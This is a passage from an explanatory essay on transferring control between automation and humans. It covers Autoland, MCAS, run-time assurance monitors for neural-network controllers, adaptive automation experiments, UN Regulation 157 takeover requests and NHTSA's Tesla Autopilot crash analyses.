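A better design would let a pilot reclaim the radio or change the runway while Autoland keeps flying. This would be a partial handback, like the one on Aeroflot 593, but at the pilot's request and with a display showing what the pilot and Autoland each control. The design would have to prevent a panicking passenger from changing the runway by accident. Garmin says it will learn from each activation where it can improve the system.

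#### How often will the trigger be wrong?

Serious incapacitation is rare, and a detector for a rare event may be wrong most of the time it goes off. Let $r_i$ be the rate of real incapacitation per flight hour, $d$ the share of those cases the system detects, and $r_f$ the rate of activations with a healthy pilot. Then the share of activations that are justified is

$$\frac{r_i\,d}{r_i\,d + r_f}$$

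As a hypothetical example, if incapacitation happened once in a million flight hours, the system always detected it, and unnecessary activations happened once in 500,000 hours, only a third of activations would be justified. Joe Casey estimates that aircraft with Autoland had flown about 250,000 hours by the end of 2025, with one automatic activation. That is far too little data to estimate the real rates.

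Such a system can still be worth having, because its mistakes are minor compared with the accidents it prevents. A healthy pilot normally has two minutes to cancel. Otherwise, the aircraft lands at a suitable airport the pilot didn't choose, crossing other aircraft's paths without detecting them and closing a runway. A shorter delay would help an unconscious pilot slightly but make unnecessary landings more common.

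Pilots of Cirrus light aircraft have had a similar argument about the whole-aircraft parachute since its introduction in 1998. Some used it when they could perhaps have landed normally, and others criticised them for it. Cirrus credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and using it has become normal.

Autoland is also hard to test fully after installation, so the first complete test in any one aircraft may be a real emergency. AvBrief's *Colorado Autoland* explains that workshops that install the system can run many checks but can't try the whole sequence before returning the aircraft, because a full activation creates an emergency in the air.

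### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX took control without these precautions. During manual flight, it trimmed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots trimmed it back up, MCAS pushed it down again after a few seconds, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

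Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to counter a system they had never heard of. They could have stopped it with two switches that cut the electric trim. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, without knowing the cause. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to command more than the pilot can overcome by pulling on the column.

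MCAS and Auto GCAS can both move the controls without pilot input, but Auto GCAS was designed to put "do no harm" first. It intervenes only when the aircraft would otherwise crash within seconds. MCAS acted on one bad sensor reading while the aircraft was flying normally.

### Run-time assurance for learned controllers

Engineers can't test a neural network in every situation it may meet, and they usually can't prove that it will always behave well. Run-time assurance is a way to use it anyway. It has three parts:

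- a **monitor**, which checks whether the aircraft is about to enter a dangerous state;
- a **switching condition**, which determines when control passes from the network to the backup;
- a **backup controller**, simple enough for engineers to verify.

Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with a human pilot in place of the network. The terrain calculation serves as the monitor, and when the time to avoid the ground runs out, the backup takes control, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

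The safety argument is short. Call a state recoverable if the backup, starting from there, would keep the aircraft safe from then on. Let $R$ be the set of all recoverable states. At each step, the monitor predicts the state $x'$ that the network's command would lead to, and chooses the command $u$ as follows:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{network}} & \text{if } x' \in R \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

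Suppose the aircraft starts in a recoverable state. If the network's command would lead to another recoverable state, the monitor lets it through. If not, the backup flies the next step. Because the current state is recoverable, the backup can do this safely and reach another recoverable state. The aircraft therefore always stays in a recoverable state, however bad the network's commands are. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup but not the network.

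#### A drone and a wall

Imagine a drone that flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second under the control of a network. The backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ metres}$$

With a margin of one metre, the drone is recoverable if it is at least 11 metres from the wall. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the drone covers one metre between checks. At 12 metres the monitor lets the network continue, because the drone will still be recoverable at 11. At 11 metres the monitor switches to the backup, and the drone stops one metre from the wall.

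If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop. It starts braking only 11 metres from the wall, so it hits it at about 3.5 metres per second. The proof was correct, but it assumed stronger braking than the drone could achieve in the tailwind. The network did nothing unusual, and the monitor worked as designed.

Engineers can plan for the worst braking they expect, which in this case means switching at 13.5 metres instead of 11. The backup will then interrupt more often when the network was about to turn away safely, which is the same nuisance problem as in Auto GCAS. These interruptions may annoy the people who depend on the network, and repeated braking may prevent a delivery drone from arriving at all.

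#### Where the guarantee stops

The monitor also needs reliable data. If it uses the same sensor as the network, one fault can cause errors in both. MCAS had no second reading to check against, and the A330 on Air France 447 lost its automatic stall protection when its airspeed readings failed. The backup should therefore depend as little as possible on whatever is likely to fail first. On Air France 447, a simple controller that used the attitude sensors to keep the wings level and hold a normal cruise pitch would not have needed airspeed readings. The aircraft nearly held level flight by itself, so such a backup might well have been enough until the probes cleared.

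Run-time assurance protects only against dangers that engineers have included in the definition of a safe state. If a network flew a drone to the wrong address without coming near a wall, the monitor would not intervene. The method therefore works best for physical limits such as terrain, speed and distance. It is much harder to apply to a system that gives advice, because nobody can write down the set of safe answers.

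For many tasks, no backup is always safe. An automated car can often stop in its lane as a minimal risk manoeuvre, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, and Autoland needs a suitable runway within range. If the best available backup is risky, designers have to compare its expected errors with those of the network and the human.

#### Returning control to the network

After an intervention, the backup can return control too early. If the drone has just moved outside the danger zone, the network may fly it straight back in, and control will switch between the two systems every fraction of a second. Designers usually prevent this with a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. The drone might have to be 15 metres from the wall and moving slowly before the network can resume.

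The network may also face a situation that was not in its training. If engineers trained it on smooth flights, it has no examples that begin with a drone hovering in front of a wall after an emergency stop. They can add such examples, but if they train it with the monitor on, it may learn to rely on being stopped. They can check for this by testing the network in simulation with the monitor off and counting its crashes. If later versions crash more often, the monitor is hiding a worse controller, much as an autopilot can hide a growing load of ice.

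## Experiments on shifting tasks between pilot and machine

Auto GCAS and Autoland take control because something has gone wrong. Researchers have also studied machines that pass tasks to and from a person while everything is working. They want to keep the person's workload reasonable and maintain the skills of someone who would otherwise only watch. If short spells of manual work kept pilots alert, an unplanned handback might be less dangerous.

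Engineers traditionally divided the work between people and machines once, when they designed the system. A well-known list edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951 set out what people did better, such as improvising and using judgement, and what machines did better, such as repetitive work. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, objects that a fixed division ignores how people's performance changes over time. They get tired, and they may do a task well in calm conditions but badly in a hurry. Airline crews already vary the division during a flight. They usually steer the aircraft themselves at take-off, let the automation manage the climb, leave nearly everything to it in cruise and take back some of the work for the descent.

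### Adaptive and adaptable automation

In adaptable automation, the human decides when to change the division of work. An ordinary autopilot is an example, according to Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, because the pilot can adjust how much it does at any time. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change, following a rule that its designers have chosen. The rule can use several kinds of trigger:

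| Trigger | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A critical event | If a missile is approaching, the ship's defences fire automatically. | The same event may overload one operator and not another. |
| Measured performance | If the operator misses too many faults, the task returns to manual control. | The measurement comes after performance has already dropped. |
| Bodily signals | If heart rate or pupil size suggests overload, the machine takes a task. | Sensors may react to small fluctuations, and some people dislike being monitored. |
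| A model of the operator | If the model predicts overload in the next minute, the machine takes a task now. | Accurate models of people are hard to build. |

Under a workload rule, the machine can take a task from an overloaded operator and give one back to an idle operator. Unlike the handback on Air France 447, a handback to an idle operator comes at an easy moment and from automation that is working properly.

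In the 1970s, William Rouse helped develop the idea of letting the machine decide when to take over a task. He argued that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for arranging it. Experiments summarised by Inagaki partly support him. Volunteers who could choose when to automate a tracking task managed their other work more efficiently, but having the choice helped less when the workload changed abruptly, and tired volunteers often failed to switch the automation on when they should have.

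A compromise is to let the system decide who does each task by default and let the operator overrule it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* reports that such a hybrid improved performance in simulated control of a robotic arm. But the operator can overrule the system only when there is time, so this leaves open who should decide in an emergency.

### Ten minutes of manual control

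Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a temporary handback makes people better at monitoring. Participants flew a flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine instruments. The automation sometimes failed, and participants had to detect the failures.

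The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Scheduled handback:** every participant took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation.
- **Handback based on performance:** participants took over for the same 10 minutes, but only if they had monitored the automation badly until then.
- **No handback:** the engine task stayed automated throughout.

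All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. In the last 40 minutes, after the manual period, the automation was again doing the engine task, and both groups with handbacks detected significantly more failures than they had before the manual period. The improvement therefore wasn't just due to people paying attention while they had the controls.

The experiment doesn't establish why the handback worked. Ten minutes with the engine instruments may have reminded participants what a fault looked like, or it may have broken the monotony. If monotony was the problem, a different task or a short rest might work equally well. The schedule also did well without measuring anything about the individual, and everyone can know when a scheduled handback is coming, which makes it attractive for a cockpit.

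The participants had to detect failures but not recover a slow or banked aircraft afterward, so the improvement was only in noticing a problem, which is the first part of responding to a handback.

### Using heart rate or pupil size

Bodily signals are appealing because they are available continuously, even when an operator is only watching and there is no performance to score. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared heart rate with performance as a trigger for shifting tasks, and also compared moving a whole task with moving part of it.

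Hilburn measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, while people worked with different amounts of automation. The physiological data suggested that moving tasks between human and machine could control mental workload. But in heavy air traffic, pupil size was about the same whether people worked manually or with automation throughout. Hilburn suggests that the measure may have reached a ceiling. If so, a trigger based on pupil size could detect that someone was busy but would not reliably detect whether the automation was helping.

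Heart rate has a similar limitation, since it did not distinguish surprised pilots from prepared ones in the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues. A system that relied on it could also misclassify a drowsy pilot as relaxed and hand over a task at a bad time.

Differences between people make the thresholds hard to set. Inagaki notes that a workload that takes up all of one operator's capacity may leave another with capacity to spare. A rule tuned to the average operator may suit neither of them.

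### Who should decide to reject a take-off?

Inagaki's example is an engine failure on the runway. Every take-off has a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the standard rule is to stop. If it fails at or above V1, the crew should take off and return for an emergency landing, because they may no longer be able to stop on the runway.

The rule is simple, but close to V1 a pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.

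Inagaki compared the losses to expect if the pilot decides with those to expect if a computer does. A much simpler version of his model shows how the argument works. Suppose an alert sounds below V1 and the computer always responds by stopping the aircraft. It then makes a mistake only if the alert is false. If $p$ is the chance that the alert is true and $R$ is the cost of an unnecessary stop, the expected loss is

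$$L_{\text{computer}} = (1-p)\,R$$

A pilot may recognise a false alert and sensibly continue, but may also choose wrongly or begin to stop too late. Let $q$ be the chance of such an error and $K$ its average cost. Then

$$L_{\text{pilot}} = q\,K$$

The computer should decide when its expected loss is smaller, which means when

$$q > (1-p)\,\frac{R}{K}$$

Suppose that one alert in five is false and that a pilot's error does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. The threshold for $q$ is then 2%. The table uses invented values for how $q$ rises as time runs out, and gives losses in units of one unnecessary stop.

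| Time left before V1 | Chance that the pilot is wrong or late | Expected loss if the pilot decides | Expected loss if the computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 4 seconds | 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 second | 30% | 3 | 0.2 |

Inagaki's fuller analysis leads to the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, who should have authority depends on the situation. Inagaki concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

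The result depends heavily on how harmful an unnecessary stop is. Braking a heavy aircraft from high speed is risky even when the runway is long enough. If an unnecessary stop were as harmful as the average pilot error, the threshold in this example would rise from 2% to 20%. Designers also can't know $q$ for a particular pilot on a particular day. They can estimate an average from simulator tests, but those estimates may be too optimistic because pilots in a simulator expect something to fail.

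#### Better messages and automatic action

A less drastic solution is to help the pilot decide faster. The usual message is "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" as well. He found mathematically that a change like this was necessary if the pilot was to keep authority at all times. But in experiments with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could move between the human and the computer.

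Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use similar reasoning to compare a warning with automatic action. Their example is a driver who has not reacted to a car braking ahead. Let $d$ be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, $m$ the chance that it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking, and $r$ the chance that the driver responds to a warning. The chances of preventing the accident are

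$$P_{\text{warning}} = d\,m\,r \qquad\qquad P_{\text{action}} = d\,m$$

If, say, $d$ is 0.95, $m$ is 0.99 and $r$ is 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Automatic action always does at least as well by this measure, because it doesn't depend on $r$. But unnecessary braking does more harm than an unnecessary warning, since another car may hit the braking car from behind.

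The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but when it only warns the driver, every moment of waiting leaves the driver less time to respond. A system that brakes automatically can wait longer, as Auto GCAS does in aircraft.

### When the automation's changes cause surprises

The main objection to adaptive automation is that it adds to the problem it is supposed to reduce. Each change of role is another chance for the crew to misunderstand who is doing what, as the crew of Aeroflot 593 did when the autopilot stopped controlling the ailerons. If a system shifted tasks six times an hour and the crew missed 1% of the shifts, they would have a wrong idea of what the automation was doing about once every 17 hours.

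Complicated triggers make this worse. In Inagaki's example, an operator believes one condition has been met when the system has detected a slightly different one. The automation follows its rule but does something the operator did not expect. In the take-off example, authority might change during the few seconds when the pilot is least able to check who has it.

Experience with silent withdrawals of automation supports announcing each transfer of a task. But an announcement takes attention, and a system that takes a task from an overloaded pilot would add a message when the pilot has little attention to spare. The system could announce a takeover briefly and leave the details on a display. A planned handback can wait until the pilot confirms it.

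Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Designers can prevent rapid switching by setting separate thresholds for taking a task from the pilot and offering it back. For example, a system might take a task when estimated workload passes 80% and offer it back only after workload has stayed below 50% for five minutes. The drawback is that the system will sometimes be slow to help.

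People can also set the rules themselves before the flight, when they have time to think. A crew could agree that the computer will decide whether to reject a take-off only in the last two seconds before V1. They wouldn't need to follow a calculation during the take-off and would know in advance what the computer was going to do. Fixed rules fit individual circumstances less well, but predictability is probably worth more for a decision this fast.

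During a task, an operator can tell the computer what they plan to do, or the computer can predict it. Inagaki reports that telling the computer gave a more precise shared understanding but could add to workload. Prediction required no effort from the operator, but a wrong prediction could cause a new surprise. Crews also have to accept automation that can take decision authority when time is short. It was not obvious that people would, so Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied their trust in such automation in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*.

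### Does more automation make failures worse?

Planned handbacks are more important if people cope worse with the failure of a system that did nearly everything for them than with the failure of one that did a little. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves performance while it works and makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder, and had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

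The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, then checked whether performance followed the same order. A rank correlation of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it declined with every step. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to resume the task after the automation failed. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased.

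The effect seemed much stronger in experiments where the added automation began to choose the action rather than only analyse information, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. An "airspeed unreliable" alert would only analyse information, whereas an aid that gives the pilot a pitch to fly would choose the action. People who no longer choose the actions may lose the habit of working out what the situation requires.

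The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only six of the experiments crossed that boundary and apparently just two of them measured how people performed after a breakdown. The correlations also describe the order of the results and not their size, so a system with a strongly negative correlation might make recovery from a failure only slightly worse.

#### Students and nuclear operators

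Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis is a poor guide to complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 experiments used people other than students. One of the four tested airline pilots in a full simulator, but it contributed no result on resuming a task after a breakdown. The experiment with air traffic controllers found no effect either way.

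In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator to see whether more automation led to worse performance after a failure, as predicted. They did not find that decline, and the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. A valve failed, while the automation, which helped crews follow procedures, kept working. A working aid could easily help crews deal with a faulty valve, so the results are little evidence of how they would manage if the aid itself broke down. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that there were only eight crews in each condition, that the test of awareness partly measured general knowledge of the plant, and that the operators' own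 ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

The objection about the valve is convincing for handbacks, because the nuclear crews never lost their aid, whereas the crew of Air France 447 lost the autopilot itself. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that results from students with a few hours' practice are a weak basis for predictions about professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. The evidence is good enough to justify caution in automating the choice of action, but not to predict how much worse an experienced pilot will perform when that automation stops.

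### How far planned handbacks can prepare a pilot

The best-supported use of regular handbacks is to keep people monitoring. This could matter a great deal in accidents like Eastern 401 and Colgan 3407, where the problem was visible on the instruments but nobody acted on it in time. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett says that people are poor monitors and often have to take over instantly in situations they rarely practise. Scheduled handbacks help with monitoring and give some practice.

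Air France 447 shows how limited that practice might be. Hand-flying in cruise for ten minutes now and then would have taught the pilot how small the stick movements should be. It would not have prepared him for the way the aircraft rolled in the degraded control law, because the normal law would still have been active during those sessions. It also would not have given him practice at recognising iced probes.

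Landman's training experiment supports the same conclusion. Varied practice prepared pilots for an unfamiliar combination of faults far better than predictable practice did. A planned handback in good weather is about as predictable as practice can be, so it probably maintains basic skills but teaches pilots little about reframing, which they still need to practise in a simulator.

Designers can make a planned handback more useful by giving the pilot the information the automation has. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, which proposes a way to make the limits of automation in air traffic management more predictable, points out that a person taking over has to understand both the situation and how the automation was handling it. Before giving back control, an autopilot could show how much roll or pitch correction it was holding and which sensors it was using. Pilots who regularly saw this in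 quiet conditions would know where to look after an abrupt disconnection.

Planned practice could also work with a machine-learning system that handles nearly all cases itself and refers only the hardest to a person. Also giving people some ordinary cases would help them stay in practice, and adding difficult past cases would prepare them better for the next hard one. People would make mistakes on some cases that the system would have handled correctly, so designers would have to choose practice cases where an error does little harm or is easy to reverse.

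## Takeover requests in automated cars

Airline pilots can practise handbacks in a simulator, but most people who buy a car that steers itself get little or no training. The software in these cars typically uses neural networks to recognise lanes, vehicles and obstacles, and the cars are probably the most widely used dangerous machines in which an ordinary person has to take over from a learned system. Researchers have timed the handback in well over a hundred experiments. Many of these used a takeover request, which is a timed warning to the driver to resume control while the automation is still working.

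The engineering body SAE International divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road, notice problems and step in whenever necessary. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car requests a takeover, so the car must detect problems and make the request early enough for the driver to respond.

### The sequence in UN Regulation No. 157

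The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed rules for takeover requests. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and applies in 57 countries and other parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. At first it limited these systems to 60 km/h. The amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) took effect in January 2023, raising the limit to 130 km/h and adding rules for changing lanes.

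The timing of the takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, depends on the reason for it. A planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit on the driver's route, is known in advance, so the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, is likely to happen at some point but is not known in advance. For unplanned events and system failures, the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

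The table shows what happens at 130 km/h if the driver does nothing, assuming the car acts as early as the rules normally allow and brakes steadily.

| Seconds after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 | It asks the driver to take over, switches off any film or game on its built-in screens, and keeps driving. |
| 4 at the latest | It makes the warning more insistent. |
| 10 | It starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing down with its hazard lights on. |
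| 13 | It may start moving towards the hard shoulder, if it can change lanes. |
| 19 | It has stopped. |

The car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and another 160 while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal upper limit for this manoeuvre. For a planned event at that speed, the request therefore has to come at least 520 metres before the exit.

After requesting a takeover, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. People sometimes describe this as the time the driver has to take over, but the car keeps steering while it slows down, and the driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again, which makes it less attractive to anyone who plans to ignore the warnings.

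#### When there isn't time to ask

Ten seconds is far too long to wait if a car ahead suddenly brakes. The regulation treats a collision as imminent if avoiding it would require braking at 5 metres per second squared or more, about half the acceleration of gravity. The system must then perform an emergency manoeuvre itself, braking as hard as necessary or steering around the obstacle. It continues driving once the danger has passed. This rule is meant to avoid a handback, because a driver who was reading a moment ago could hardly do better.

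After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control computer, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, without waiting the ten seconds. Because the system may no longer be able to meet the other requirements, the regulation requires only that it aim for a safe transition to the driver. The FAA made a similar exception for autopilot faults that require immediate disconnection. In both cases, the driver or pilot has the least protection when the automation fails most severely. A rule probably could not avoid this without requiring a second, independent system.

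#### Checking that the driver is available

The car must also check that the driver could respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must detect at least two signs of an available driver in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Otherwise, it gives a warning, then issues a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

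A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could therefore travel for about 64 seconds before the car stops: 30 until the signs expire, 15 of warning, 10 of takeover request and 9 of braking. The car is supposed to drive without the driver's help during that time, so the delay is not necessarily alarming.

The check detects sleeping drivers well, but it can't show whether a driver who is awake knows what is happening on the road, because someone absorbed in a film also blinks and moves their head.

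### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies to find out what makes drivers take over faster or more slowly. Zhang and colleagues found shorter average times when:

- the situation was more urgent;
- the driver was not holding a device such as a phone;
- the driver was not looking at some other task;
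- the driver had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment;
- the request used sound or vibration, rather than only a visual signal or no request at all.

Age had no consistent effect.

The effect of urgency makes the other results harder to interpret. Drivers who see that they have plenty of time may finish a sentence before they take the wheel, so those who respond slowly may have been able to respond faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Similarly, a fast average in urgent tests doesn't prove that a short warning is enough, since it may only show that people hurry when they have to.

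Practice may make takeovers in experiments faster than those on the road. Participants who have just had one takeover are faster at the next, but a driver on a motorway may not have had a takeover request for months. The pilots in the stall experiments had a comparable advantage when they knew what to expect.

#### Why the average is a poor guide

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and spread of takeover times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow drivers down on average also tend to make their times more variable. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses.

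| Average time | Standard deviation | Drivers who need more than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.3% |
| 6 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1.4% |
| 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 9.4% |

If drivers' average response time doubles, about five times as many fail to respond within ten seconds, or about 35 times as many if the spread doubles too. A designer who tests a new in-car game and looks only at the average could badly underestimate how often drivers will respond late.

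Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, also note in their lecture slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that their meta-analysis used each study's average, so some individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Under Regulation 157, a slow driver in a working car mostly causes an unnecessary stop, but the same driver might crash if the system simply disengaged.

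#### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Martens and Zhang also note that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel and press the brake within a second or two without knowing whether there is a truck in the next lane. Looking up is quick, but to understand the situation the driver also has to find the other vehicles, judge their speeds and work out why the car issued the takeover request, which takes longer and depends on traffic. In Landman's terms, the driver needs a new frame, and can be physically ready to steer before forming one.

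Regulation 157 deals well with drivers who respond too late, but it is less clear that it deals with those who respond too early. The transition ends when the driver deactivates the system, so someone who takes over after two seconds loses at least eight seconds of automated driving that they could have used to look around. It might be better for drivers to look around before taking the wheel, but a loud, escalating alarm encourages them to take the wheel first.

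### The new UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts and were not yet in force in early October. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the first, UN Regulation No. 185, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. The second is for countries that use a different system of vehicle approval, including the United States. Each country then decides whether to include it in its own law, according to the US road safety regulator's request for comments (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

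Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle security company, describes rules that distinguish systems that need a person as a fallback from those that don't. A system that needs one must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. This could solve the problem of the driver who responds too early, if "ready" means more than awake and holding the wheel.

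The rules also change how a manufacturer proves that a system is safe. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), they rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark and more on monitoring cars in use and on a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). A fixed minimum such as ten seconds is easy to check but is the same for every driver and road, whereas a safety case can take account of a driver who was reading in heavy traffic. However, the manufacturer chooses most of the evidence in a safety case, so its value as a check depends heavily on how critically the authorities read it.

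Level 2 systems, classified as partial automation, come under separate United Nations rules. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed to let these systems do more. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, called the resulting technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Its concern is understandable because drivers have less reason to watch a system that handles nearly everything.

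### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines automatic steering with cruise control. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers an estimated 830,000 cars and examines sixteen crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In these crashes, Autopilot on average "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact."

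The finding doesn't show that Tesla's software switched itself off to shift the blame to the driver. NHTSA gave no reason for the timing, and it counted the crashes as Autopilot crashes anyway. A collision warning had sounded in most of them and automatic emergency braking had intervened in about half, so Autopilot may often have disengaged because the car had finally detected the obstacle. The figure is also an average over a small group of crashes, and it excludes drivers who took over successfully.

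The figure shows that the handback came too late to serve as a warning. At 110 km/h a car covers 30 metres in a second, and even trained pilots needed about four seconds to respond to a surprise stall. But the drivers did not have to wait for Autopilot to disengage before acting. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds. NHTSA had more detailed data for eleven of the crashes. In all eleven, the car had registered hands on the wheel, but the driver had taken no evasive action between two and five seconds before the impact.

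Autopilot checked for attention mainly through the steering wheel, and by that measure these drivers did what it required. Nine of the eleven got no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine got none at all. This is the clearest evidence here that drivers can have their hands on the controls without understanding what is happening on the road.

#### The larger crash analysis

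NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) extends the review to 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially reported to be in use. Investigators excluded many of them because another driver was at fault, Autopilot had not been fully engaged or there was too little evidence. In 211 of the remaining crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard.

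| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

NHTSA concluded that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes or made them less severe. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver never braked or braked only in the last second before the crash.

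In 90 of the 109 crashes in the same table, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds. Even a car that detected everything a human could see and requested a takeover immediately could not have given the driver the ten seconds that Regulation 157 allows. For most of these hazards, the car would have had to brake by itself, and a takeover request could only have supplemented the braking.

A takeover request also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. Regulation 157 requires a system to recognise every situation in which it must give back control, which is difficult for a learned system. If its network classifies a parked fire engine as empty road, that classification won't trigger braking or a takeover request. Making requests louder or earlier wouldn't help with such an error.

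This evidence does not show whether driving with Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it. Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of the crashes and did not treat a simple comparison of crash rates as proof.

#### Steering that switched itself off

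NHTSA believes another 111 crashes followed an accidental handback. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, automatic steering switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed. The driver apparently did not realise that nobody was steering. Investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. The automation switched off silently, as it did on Aeroflot 593, but a car can leave its lane within a second or two.

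NHTSA found a simple alternative in other manufacturers' cars, which suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. Automation that resumes by itself can cause trouble, as the flight director did on Air France 447 when it returned in a different mode. A car that resumes exactly what it was doing before is much less likely to surprise the driver. The design also lets drivers make small corrections without losing the automation, which gives them more reason to stay involved.

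In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall for all its models with any version of Autopilot. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might sometimes be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control. The crashes in NHTSA's analysis all happened before the recall, so they can't show whether the recall's changes worked.

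### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

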